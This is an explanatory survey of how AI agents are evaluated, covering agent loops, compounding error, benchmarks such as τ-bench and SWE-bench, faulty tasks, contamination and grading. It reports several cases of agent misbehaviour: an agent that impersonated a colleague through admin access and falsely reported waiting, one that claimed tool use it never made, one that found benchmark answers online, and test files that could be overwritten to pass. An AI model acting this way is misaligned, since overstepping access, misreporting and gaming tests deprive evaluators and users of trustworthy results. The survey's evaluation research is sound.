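# How AI agents are evaluated, and how far they can be relied on in science and society

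## What an AI agent is and how it differs from a model that answers once

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, taking many steps towards a goal and changing things along the way. Businesses use agents to repair software and answer customers, and researchers have begun to give them data analyses and whole experiments. When a chatbot answers a question, it produces one piece of text that a person can read and check. An agent may also edit files, send messages or move money, and the record of its work may run to hundreds of steps. Agent evaluation examines both the record and the changes to find out what the agent can do and how far people should rely on it.

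### The loop

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a database or press a button without other software. The software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions is called the *harness* (many papers call it a *scaffold*). On each turn, the harness sends the model the goal, the instructions and an account of what has happened so far. The model replies with an action, usually a call to one of the tools in a fixed format. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the account, which the model uses to pick its next action. This repeats until a stopping rule applies, for instance when the model reports that the task is finished or the limit on steps is reached.

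*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the loop more formally. At step t, the agent receives an observation from its environment and retrieves relevant information from memory. The model uses both to propose an action. A checking stage validates the proposal, and the tool call then updates the environment and the memory for step t+1. This update makes agents awkward to test, because from the second step onwards the model's input depends on its own earlier output.

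In an invented example, a customer writes to an airline's support agent to cancel a booking. The airline's written policy allows a full refund within 24 hours of purchase and only a travel credit after that. It also requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any cancellation. The request, the policy and a criterion for success make up the *task*. The agent has four *tools*, functions that the harness can execute for it: look up a booking, cancel it, issue a refund, and issue a credit.

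The model first looks up the booking, and the harness returns a record showing that the customer bought the ticket 17 hours ago. The agent tells the customer that a full refund is available and asks for confirmation. The customer agrees. The agent calls the cancellation tool and gets a timeout error, which does not show whether the cancellation went through. It looks up the booking again, finds the status "cancelled", issues the refund, tells the customer that the money is on its way, and stops.

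That was one *run*, a single attempt by one agent at one task from start to finish. The *trajectory* is the ordered record of everything the agent saw, wrote and did during the run. The *environment* is whatever the agent can observe and change, which here is the booking database and the customer. In a short run like this, *memory* is the account that the harness passes back on every turn. An agent that works for hours also needs notes or summaries, because the account becomes too long for the model to read at once. The *end state* is the condition of the environment when the run stops, which here is one booking marked as cancelled and one refund of the right amount.

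The end state can differ from what the agent reports. Had the agent skipped the refund call, its closing message to the customer could have been word for word the same. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes the Claude models, draws this line with a similar example: an agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. (The guide's words for run, trajectory and end state are "trial", "transcript" and "outcome".)

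### Competing definitions, and autonomy as a matter of degree

The word "agent" is much older than language models and has many meanings. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which, taken literally, includes a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues covers only systems whose actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance.

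The companies that sell agents do not agree either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which describes what the user gets ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), with Anthropic's, which depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic separates agents from *workflows*, in which programmers fix the sequence of model calls and tool calls in code. A support system that always looks up the booking, has a model classify the request, and then runs one of three scripts would be a workflow under Anthropic's definition and quite possibly an agent under OpenAI's.

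The software developer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use the word "agent" assume that everyone else shares their definition. This matters for evaluation because, as Lassiter and Bent point out, researchers may test systems with very different abilities and describe them all in the same terms. A list of what was in the system (the model, the harness, the tools, and the people whose approval was required) is more useful to readers of a test result than the label "agent".

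Most definitions mention autonomy, which comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as the capacity to act without outside direction, and they adapt their graded scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) also adopts the view that autonomy is continuous and has several dimensions, including the deployment context. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents into five levels by what the user still has to do. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At the next two, the user becomes a collaborator and then a consultant whom the agent asks for guidance. At the top two levels, the user only approves or observes.

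Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program whose only tool is a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background. Separating the two seems more useful for interpreting test results. If a supervisor approved every refund during testing, the success rate is poor evidence of how the same agent will perform once the airline removes the supervisor, even though the model and tools have not changed.

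### From 2022 to 2026

The current design goes back to ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates written reasoning with tool calls and reads each result before it reasons further. In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in such a loop. The model split a user's goal into sub-tasks and worked through them without further instructions. AutoGPT drew a great deal of attention, but users soon found that it got stuck repeating itself.

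Those early systems used prompts to make a general text model act as an agent. Developers now train models to act as agents. Xu describes fine-tuning on recorded tool calls and their outcomes, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcome of a whole sequence of actions. Sessions have also become longer and often involve several agents. Anthropic describes a harness in which a planner, a generator and an evaluator built complete applications over coding sessions of several hours, using structured files to pass information from one session to the next.

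### What changes for the evaluator

An agent's actions can have side effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A grader who only checks whether the code arrived will record a failure but miss the altered user account, which nobody restored. Repeating an action that seems to have failed can also do harm. In one benchmark the paper cites, a simple retry after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. The timeout in the airline run posed the same risk, because a second refund call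 after a timeout like that could have paid the customer twice.

Many paths are valid. The airline's agent could have asked for confirmation before it looked up the booking, or looked the booking up twice, and still have served the customer properly, so a grader cannot simply compare the trajectory with a model answer. Even a check on the end state can be too narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy, one that gave the user a better result than the test's author had foreseen. (Whether the airline would call that a better result is another matter.)

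An agent's early errors alter the inputs to its later steps. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work at a computer's command line, and describes one that tried at its second step to move into a project folder. The command failed without printing an error, so the agent proceeded as if it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. No error message appeared until step 23. Nearly every action in between would have been reasonable if the command had worked, so a grader who scored each step separately would have found little wrong with most of them.

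Nobody can test the model without a harness, and the choice of harness can change the result. Zhao and colleagues saw GPT-5 pass 34% of tasks in one harness and 45% in another. The harness can even supply the answer. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider had shut down the coordinating agent, and the final answer then came from the harness, which is ordinary software, rather than from any agent's reasoning.

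### The arithmetic of compounding error

Suppose a task takes N steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the run. The chance of success is then p^N. For 100 steps, this is about 37% when p is 99% and about 90% when p is 99.9%. A 1% error rate would be excellent in a model that answers once, but it ruins nearly two in three of these 100-step runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at step 69.

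The calculation explains why long tasks are hard, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a real agent will succeed, partly because an agent can recover from a wrong step. If the agent caught and fully repaired nine errors out of ten, an error rate of 1% would have the same effect as one of 0.1%, and the chance of success would rise from 37% to 90%.

Real agents do repair errors, though nowhere near that reliably in the runs studied so far. Of the 610 successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, 71%, or about 433, had recovered from at least one error. They also identified a decisive error in each of 1,184 failed runs, so about 27% of the runs with an error succeeded. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure: after a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs. Most of the runs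 in both studies come from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. As a rough guide, if agents repaired 30% of their errors, the 37% in the textbook case would rise to about 50%.

These rates will not hold for every model. The seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Small models can do worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a simulated customer-service benchmark and found errors in 96% of its runs. The model recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps. A language model did the grading, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

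An agent's ability to recover from mistakes seems to depend a lot on whether its environment gives useful feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, finds that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often overlook their own mistakes but recover anyway because the environment returns informative feedback, whereas agents operating a computer more often notice that something is wrong but stay stuck.

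The formula also wrongly assumes that errors are independent. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step makes the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. For the same measured accuracy per step, this clustering leaves more runs free of errors than the formula predicts. At an average error rate of 1%, a run of 100 steps contains one error on average, and if errors fall independently, 37% of runs contain none. If errors always came in bursts of ten, only about one run in ten would contain a burst, and roughly 90% would have no errors.

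Part of this clustering may come from the tasks, since a hard task leads to repeated errors even if earlier errors don't cause later ones. Wang and colleagues raise this caveat about most of the evidence. They also cite an experiment that avoids this problem, in which Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong outputs into a model's history and found that its later accuracy fell.

Wang and colleagues combine repair and dependence in a small model where a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed for good. Suppose that at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no recovery, about 10% of runs have not failed for good after 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, that share rises to about 60%. The numbers are invented, but they show how much it can matter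 whether an agent catches its errors, even if it makes them at the same rate.

It is therefore worth measuring separately whether agents act on the evidence they have. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A sample of failures cannot show how often agents do act on such evidence, but Zhao and colleagues also studied successful runs. Signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Per-step accuracy does not measure whether agents respond to such signs, so evaluators have to run the whole task and check the outcome.

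## Choosing and building the test tasks

The choice of tasks depends on the decision the test will inform. Suppose the airline from the earlier example wants to know whether its support agent can issue refunds without a supervisor's approval. The tasks should be refund and cancellation requests in roughly the mix that customers send, including many that the policy forbids, because the airline's main worry is paying people who have no claim. The booking system in the test should sometimes time out. The agent should have a refund tool that works without approval, as it would in service. If the airline only wants to choose between two models for drafting replies that staff will edit, it can leave out the refund tool, and the tasks mainly need to be hard enough that the models score differently.

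The pass mark also depends on the decision. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough for an assistant whose work somebody reviews, but unacceptable for an agent that works alone.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give two conditions for a meaningful score. *Task validity* holds if an agent can solve the task exactly when it has the ability the test is supposed to measure. *Outcome validity* holds if the grader awards a pass exactly when the agent has solved the task. Several of the best-known task sets fail at least one of these conditions.

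### Simulated, replayed and live environments

In a simulated environment, software stands in for the real system, so an agent that issues a wrong refund loses no real money. *T1-Bench* (2026), a set of service tasks such as booking and cancellation, uses fixed data and working tools, so evaluators can start every run from the same state and repeat it as often as their budget allows. Simulated environments are limited in realism because they contain only the complications that their builders thought of.

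A replayed environment is a recording of a system. ITBench-AA, listed alongside Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, gives the agent snapshots of computer-system failures and asks which components caused them. The evidence is identical in every run, and the agent can't damage anything. Because a snapshot can't change in response to the agent's actions, the test shows whether an agent can diagnose a fault but gives very little evidence of whether it can repair one.

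Live environments are the most realistic, but tests in them are the hardest to repeat. OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, has some of them work on real websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, which lowered one agent's measured success there by 28 percentage points even though the agent had not become any worse. Mistakes in a live environment also have real consequences, so it usually makes sense to run many simulated trials first and then a small live trial under supervision.

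### τ-bench as a worked example

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024 (τ, the Greek letter tau, stands for "tool-agent-user"). The original set has 165 tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*. Its builders designed the databases and tools and wrote the customers' scenarios by hand, but used a language model to help fill the databases.

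In each run, a second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools that read or change the database. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with a *goal state* that the task's author prepared. If the customer needed a piece of information, the software also searches the agent's replies for it. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. The tasks require fairly few actions. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports an average of three tool calls in the correct solution, spread over a conversation of roughly 30 to 50 turns.

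Comparing end states lets the agent take any valid path, but it detects only actions that change something. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how far runs departed from the reference solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changed the database reduced the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each one that only gathered information. The researchers conclude that safeguards should focus on actions that change the database. That seems sensible, although the grading method must explain part of the gap, since a redundant lookup doesn't change the database.

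The tools' permissions also affect what a test measures. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the policy document in the airline domain warns twice that the booking tool does not check the cancellation rules. If the agent requests a forbidden cancellation, the tool carries it out. The test therefore measures whether the agent follows the policy unaided, and its results would be too pessimistic for an airline whose own booking system blocks such cancellations. The same study used its own model to play the customer, and it warns against comparing its scores with published ones because changing the simulated customer can change the score.

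### The successors, and current scores

τ²-bench followed in June 2025. It added a telecom domain in which, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, the customer can use tools as well as the agent. This resembles a call to technical support, where the agent may have to talk the caller through changing a setting on the phone. Success rates dropped significantly when agents had to guide a user instead of doing everything themselves, according to the summary in Codesota's *TauBench (airline)*.

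Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes the March 2026 release, which added voice calls and a banking domain. The banking agent has to search 698 internal documents, and each task requires an average of 18.6 of them, according to Sierra. When a customer disputes a payment, for instance, the agent may have to find the right policy, block the card, register the dispute and credit the account provisionally, in the correct order. Some of the tools are mentioned only in the documents. Excluding voice, the release contains 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026).

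Scores now differ widely between domains. *Tau2 Telecom*, from the tracker LLM Stats, lists 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In banking, the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of tasks, and only 40% when Sierra gave it the exact documents it needed, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, has since measured 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored less than a point lower, too close to rank the three with any confidence.

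Sierra also reports that voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks on a clean line and 26–38% with noise and interruptions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before replying. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Airline* lists a best score of 76.5% on the τ² airline tasks. But developers reported all 20 results for their own models, and the tasks had faults that Sierra corrected only in the 2026 release.

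### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

Cuadron and colleagues, who work at Amazon, found the faults in τ-bench by checking the reference solutions against the written policies. In one shop task, the goal state required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, although the policy allows exchanges only for a different option. In one airline task, the reference solution sent a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer has changed or cancelled the booking. This customer did not want to do either, so an agent that correctly sent nothing would have failed. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard that leaves out the faulty tasks, mentions others with the wrong passenger details or with travel dates in the past.

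In total, 24 of the 50 airline tasks had errors. An agent that passed every sound task and failed every faulty one would score 52% on the full set, so any higher score on that set includes passes on faulty tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were consistently more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better on the sound tasks, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

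SWE-bench Verified grades agents differently, by running hidden tests on the code they write. Each of its 500 tasks is a problem report from an open-source Python project, and the agent has to fix the code. The tests come from the change that the project's developers made when they fixed the problem themselves. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems, but many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

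Over a third of the audited problems (35.5%) had tests that required particular implementation details. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the report doesn't mention. For example, one report describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests cover three.

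OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set built in a similar way, and later in 2026 audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with software agents judged 200 of these broken, while a separate panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

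The audits chose their samples differently, so the headline percentages are not comparable:

| Task set | What the auditors examined | Judged faulty | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | All 50 tasks | 24 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently | At least 59.4%, about 82 tasks | At least 16%, if the other 362 are all sound |
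| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 286 of 731, chosen by an automated filter | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | 27% or 34%, if the other 445 are all sound |

Auditing only the tasks that a model fails will mostly uncover faults that lower scores, because faults that raise scores are more likely to be in the tasks it passes. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect fixes. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 27% of its tasks are broken, the best model must be passing broken tasks amounting to at least 8% or so of the whole set. If 34% are broken, that minimum rises to 14%. Some of these passes occur because the tests check too little. Others may occur because the model guessed correctly what the hidden tests require, or had seen the answer before.

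### Contamination and answers found online

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included test tasks or their solutions. It is hard to avoid when the tasks come from public code. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these problems, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem report doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

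To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced an original fix from a fragment of the problem report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its solution from only the task's ID number. GPT-5 could see the solutions while it asked, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not given too much away. The exercise shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

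An agent with internet access can also find the answer during the run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a case from CORE-Bench, where agents are supposed to reproduce published results by running the original code. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead found the result in a copy of the benchmark's dataset on the website Hugging Face, and wrote that the dataset was for testing AI agents. Using new tasks does not prevent this if the answers are online, because even a model trained before the task existed could look them up.

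### Tasks that an idle agent passes

Zhu and colleagues tested τ-bench with an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35%. The empty responses could pass because some customers ask for things the policy forbids, so the correct end state is an unchanged database. An agent that crashes at the first step also leaves the database unchanged. In the shop domain, the agent that returned empty responses passed 6% of the tasks.

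These tasks are worth including because an agent that refunds everyone is dangerous, but the grader should also check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer the request was denied. An agent could also pass 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks by copying the entire database into its reply, because the grader searched the reply for required text.

### Saturation

A task set is *saturated* when the best agents score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. The τ² telecom domain is saturated, with three models scoring between 98.9% and 99.3%. It could still show that an update has made an agent worse, but it is of little use for choosing between the best agents.

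Faulty tasks can hide saturation by keeping the top score well below 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it looked as if models were slowly working through the hard tasks that remained. This slowdown led OpenAI to ask whether the models or the tasks were at fault.

### Checks before trusting a score

Zhu and colleagues combined their two conditions with a third part on honest reporting to make the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*. They applied it to ten popular task sets and found that seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting.

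The easiest checks use simple scripted agents. An agent that does nothing should fail, and so should one that outputs all the data it can reach. An agent that carries out the reference solution should pass; if it doesn't, the task may be impossible. The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) are meant to have no legitimate solution, so even the original fix should fail. *ImpossibleBench* tested both the original fix and an empty one, and removed any task that either could pass. This eliminated 8.8% of one type of task and 3.4% of another in the SWE-bench part of the set.

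A reference solution cannot show that tests are too strict, because the tests were written to fit it. In the `get_annotation` task, for example, the original fix passes. To find overly strict tests, someone who hasn't seen the reference solution has to solve the task from the instructions alone, or engineers have to compare the tests with the instructions line by line. The checklist also recommends looking for odd patterns in trial runs, such as agents that always fail an easy task or succeed only on the hard ones.

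Evaluators can block access to pages that contain the answers and search the trajectories for visits to them. The answers must also be inaccessible inside the environment. Zhu and colleagues found that in SWE-Lancer, another set of programming tasks, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. Evaluators should start each run from a clean copy of the environment and use frozen copies of websites where possible.

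Evaluators can address contamination by using private or newly written tasks and by probing for it, as OpenAI did. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating fresh variants of tasks, which also makes the answers harder to look up. To help evaluators spot saturation, Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* tracks the share of tasks that at least one agent has solved. As that share approaches 100%, evaluators need harder tasks, but they should first audit any tasks that no agent has solved.

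Newer work automates part of the checklist. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, built BenchGuard, which has language models compare a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment, and report contradictions for experts to judge. It found 12 faults, all of which the original authors confirmed, in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to check. In one case, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. On 50 bioinformatics tasks, five models together found 20 of the 24 errors that human experts had identified, for less than $15. Tu and colleagues did not establish how many of the other reports were false alarms. BenchGuard does not cover open-ended conversations, so people still have to read a customer-service test's policy and check its goal states.

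Repairs create a smaller problem, because one name can then cover several different tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports using 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because the others did not run reliably on Epoch's computers, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anyone publishing a score should therefore state which version of the task set they used and how many tasks it included.

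## Grading a run

After a run, the evaluator can grade four things: the end state of the environment, the agent's final answer, the trajectory, and any side effects or broken rules. A run can look good on one of these and bad on another, so whether the agent passes often depends on which ones the evaluator grades.

### What each kind of evidence catches and misses

A check on the end state, such as τ-bench's comparison of databases, catches an agent that promises a refund but never issues it. It misses any error that doesn't change the final database. For example, an airline agent that cancelled a booking before asking the customer to confirm would leave the same database as one that asked first, as the policy requires.

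The final answer matters most when the task is to provide one, such as telling a customer how much luggage she can bring. Graders usually compare it with a reference answer, and they can check files the same way. Agents' Last Exam, a set of over 1,000 professional tasks described in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), compares the agent's output with hidden references. This method catches wrong results but doesn't show how the agent arrived at a right one. The agent may have looked up the luggage rule, recalled an old version that happens to still be correct, or guessed.

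The trajectory usually settles that question. It also shows near misses, such as an attempt to cancel the wrong booking that failed only because of a mistyped number. But trajectories take a long time to read, and a grader who expects particular steps may penalise an agent for finding a different route. ITmedia's *AIコーディング、スコア低下の理由をベンチマークは答えない* (2026) summarises Google's advice. When a simple task has one best solution, developers can test for a specific step, such as whether an agent asked about the weather calls its search tool. For complex tasks, Google advises against requiring a fixed order of tool calls, because an unexpected route may be entirely correct.

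Side effects and broken rules need their own checks because a task's success criterion rarely covers them. If the agent in the simulated software company had received its answer, a check on the answer would have passed the run despite the altered user account. An evaluator can compare the whole environment before and after the run and search the trajectory for forbidden actions, but these checks miss anything that nobody thought to record or forbid. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks, includes separate safety reports for this purpose.

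### Why the agent's own report is not evidence

In October 2026 Google published four lessons in what it calls "evaluation engineering", drawn from building a plugin that lets coding agents operate its cloud services. According to ITmedia (2026), a Japanese technology news site, Google at first used a *judge*, a language model that grades runs against written criteria, and gave it only the agent's closing message. In a test with 11 prompts, the judge failed three runs that had met the criteria. Suppose one criterion is that the agent checks a command's syntax before running it. If the agent does this but doesn't mention it in the closing message, a judge that reads only that message can't detect the check.

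The opposite error, crediting an agent with work it didn't do, is more dangerous. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini that pretended to add up some numbers with its code tool but never called the tool. A grader therefore needs the harness's record of the tool calls, with their parameters and results, because what the model writes about its actions is only a claim, even in the middle of the trajectory.

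That record has to be fairly detailed. Google found that an agent was searching documentation without following the instructions in one of its skills (packages of guidance for particular kinds of work). The harness had loaded the skill and run the search in the same turn, but it passed the skill's instructions to the model only on the next turn, so the model had not yet seen them when it searched. A plain chronological list of tool calls would have made this hard to see, and the fault would probably have been attributed to the model rather than the harness.

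Errors can also end a run before the agent does anything revealing. Google therefore combines tests in which the agent acts in an isolated environment with tests in which it only describes its plan. In one task, a permissions error cut the run short. When Google asked for only the plan, it didn't account for the organisation's policies or the need for an administrator's approval. ITmedia reports that about half of Google's most important findings came from comparing the two kinds of test. A plan can expose a missing step, but a good plan doesn't show that the agent would follow it.

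### Scoring the process

Gritta and colleagues at Huawei and University College London propose a way to score the agent's trajectory. For each task, people write a *compliance checklist* of yes-or-no questions about the steps the agent should take. A judge answers them from the full trajectory, and the *compliance score* is the percentage of "yes" answers. In a weighted version, riskier steps count for more. The researchers tried to make the questions independent of each other, so that an agent that makes one early mistake can still earn later points.

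One of their tasks asks how many points all the Formula 1 drivers older than 28 scored in the race after the one where Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. The checklist has 12 questions, including whether the agent looked up the race calendar and whether it used code to add up the points. The agent based on o3-mini didn't look up the calendar, picked the wrong race and scored 25 out of 100. GPT-4.1 found the right answer but added the points without the code tool, which reduced its weighted score to 84. GPT-4.1-mini got the answer wrong but followed nearly every step and received the highest score, 97.

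It is debatable whether an agent needs a code tool to add five small numbers, and Gritta and colleagues don't settle the question. The score measures how well the agent follows a protocol, so it is only as useful as that protocol. For the airline, it would be much more useful to check whether the customer confirmed before the agent cancelled.

The study covered 15 tasks from GAIA, a public set of questions that require research with tools, and five new tasks whose answers could not have leaked:

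| Model in the agent | Weighted compliance, GAIA | Correct answers, GAIA | Weighted compliance, new tasks | Correct answers, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 8 of 15 | 79.8 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2 | 5 of 15 | 79.6 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | 44.3 | 6 of 15 | 39.7 | 2 of 5 |

On GAIA, o3-mini answered one more question correctly than GPT-4.1-mini, but its compliance was far lower. A difference of one question means very little. The compliance scores are based on 99 checks and distinguish the two agents much more clearly. They are more useful for choosing an agent that must follow a procedure, though 20 tasks are too few to show how well the method would work for other kinds of task.

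### Code, judges and human markers

Anthropic's *Test plugins with evals* lists typical graders: a text search of the agent's reply, a check on whether it called a particular tool, and a rubric that a second model applies. The first two are ordinary code, which costs little to run and gives the same result every time, but can only check what its author could write as a rule. A rule can also reject correct work that its author didn't foresee, as happened in the `get_annotation` task.

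Judges can grade qualities that are hard to reduce to rules, such as whether an email suits the situation or an edited picture meets the request. *OSWorld 2.0* uses code wherever possible, and judges account for 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score on any one task. Its judges answer yes-or-no checklists, and their instructions are tested on correct results and on similar-looking wrong results before being accepted.

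Human markers normally provide the standard for checking a judge, but they are slow, and runs can be long. In the Formula 1 task, the GPT-4.1-mini agent's context grew to 750,000 tokens, very roughly half a million words. People also disagree with each other, as the two reviews of SWE-bench Pro showed.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* shows that models can be unreliable judges of how safely agents behave. Government-backed testers from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, France and elsewhere ran two models as agents on about 1,500 tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked the verdicts. One judge disagreed with the people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the judges were too lenient, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies.

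Errors of this size can change the conclusion. Suppose people rate 40% of runs as safe, and a judge's verdicts differ from theirs on 23% of runs. If all the differences were runs that the judge wrongly passed, it would rate 63% as safe. If they were split evenly between wrongful passes and wrongful failures, it would rate 40% as safe, and the total would look right even though 23% of the verdicts were wrong. Evaluators should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

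Gritta and colleagues got much better results. GPT-4.1 agreed with human markers on 95.6% of the GAIA checklist answers and 98.1% of those for the new tasks, while o3-mini agreed on 91.3% and 74.1%. The questions probably explain much of the difference between the studies. Deciding whether a whole trajectory was safe takes judgement, unlike checking whether an agent called its code tool. Gritta and colleagues noticed that ambiguous questions produced less stable verdicts. But the two studies also used different models and languages, so comparing them doesn't show how much the wording of the questions matters on its own.

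High agreement with people can also overstate how well a judge grades. People answered "yes" to about 83% of the checklist questions for GPT-4.1's GAIA runs, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed with them about 83% of the time.

Opinions differ on who should write the rubrics. Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* describes a service that generates pass-or-fail tests for each case from the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. Gritta and colleagues consider automatic question-writing unfeasible for now and want experts to write the questions. Either way, evaluators should have people mark a sample of runs from the actual task before trusting a judge, since a judge that does well in one field may do badly in another.

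Using one model in several roles creates a further risk. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports OSWorld 2.0 tests in which qwen3.7-plus acted as the agent, the judge and the simulated user. If the model misreads an instruction when acting as the agent, it may misread the grading criterion in the same way when acting as the judge. This probably has little effect on the total score, because code determines most of it.

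### Full completion and partial credit

The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim, which involves finding the right amount among messy receipts, looking for evidence in email and bank records, reacting to a new message that arrives halfway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency. The graders check the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, so each task gets a score between 0 and 1.

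There are two common ways to combine these scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same tasks, defines them as follows, where sᵢ is the score on task i and N is the number of tasks:

- Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N
- Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

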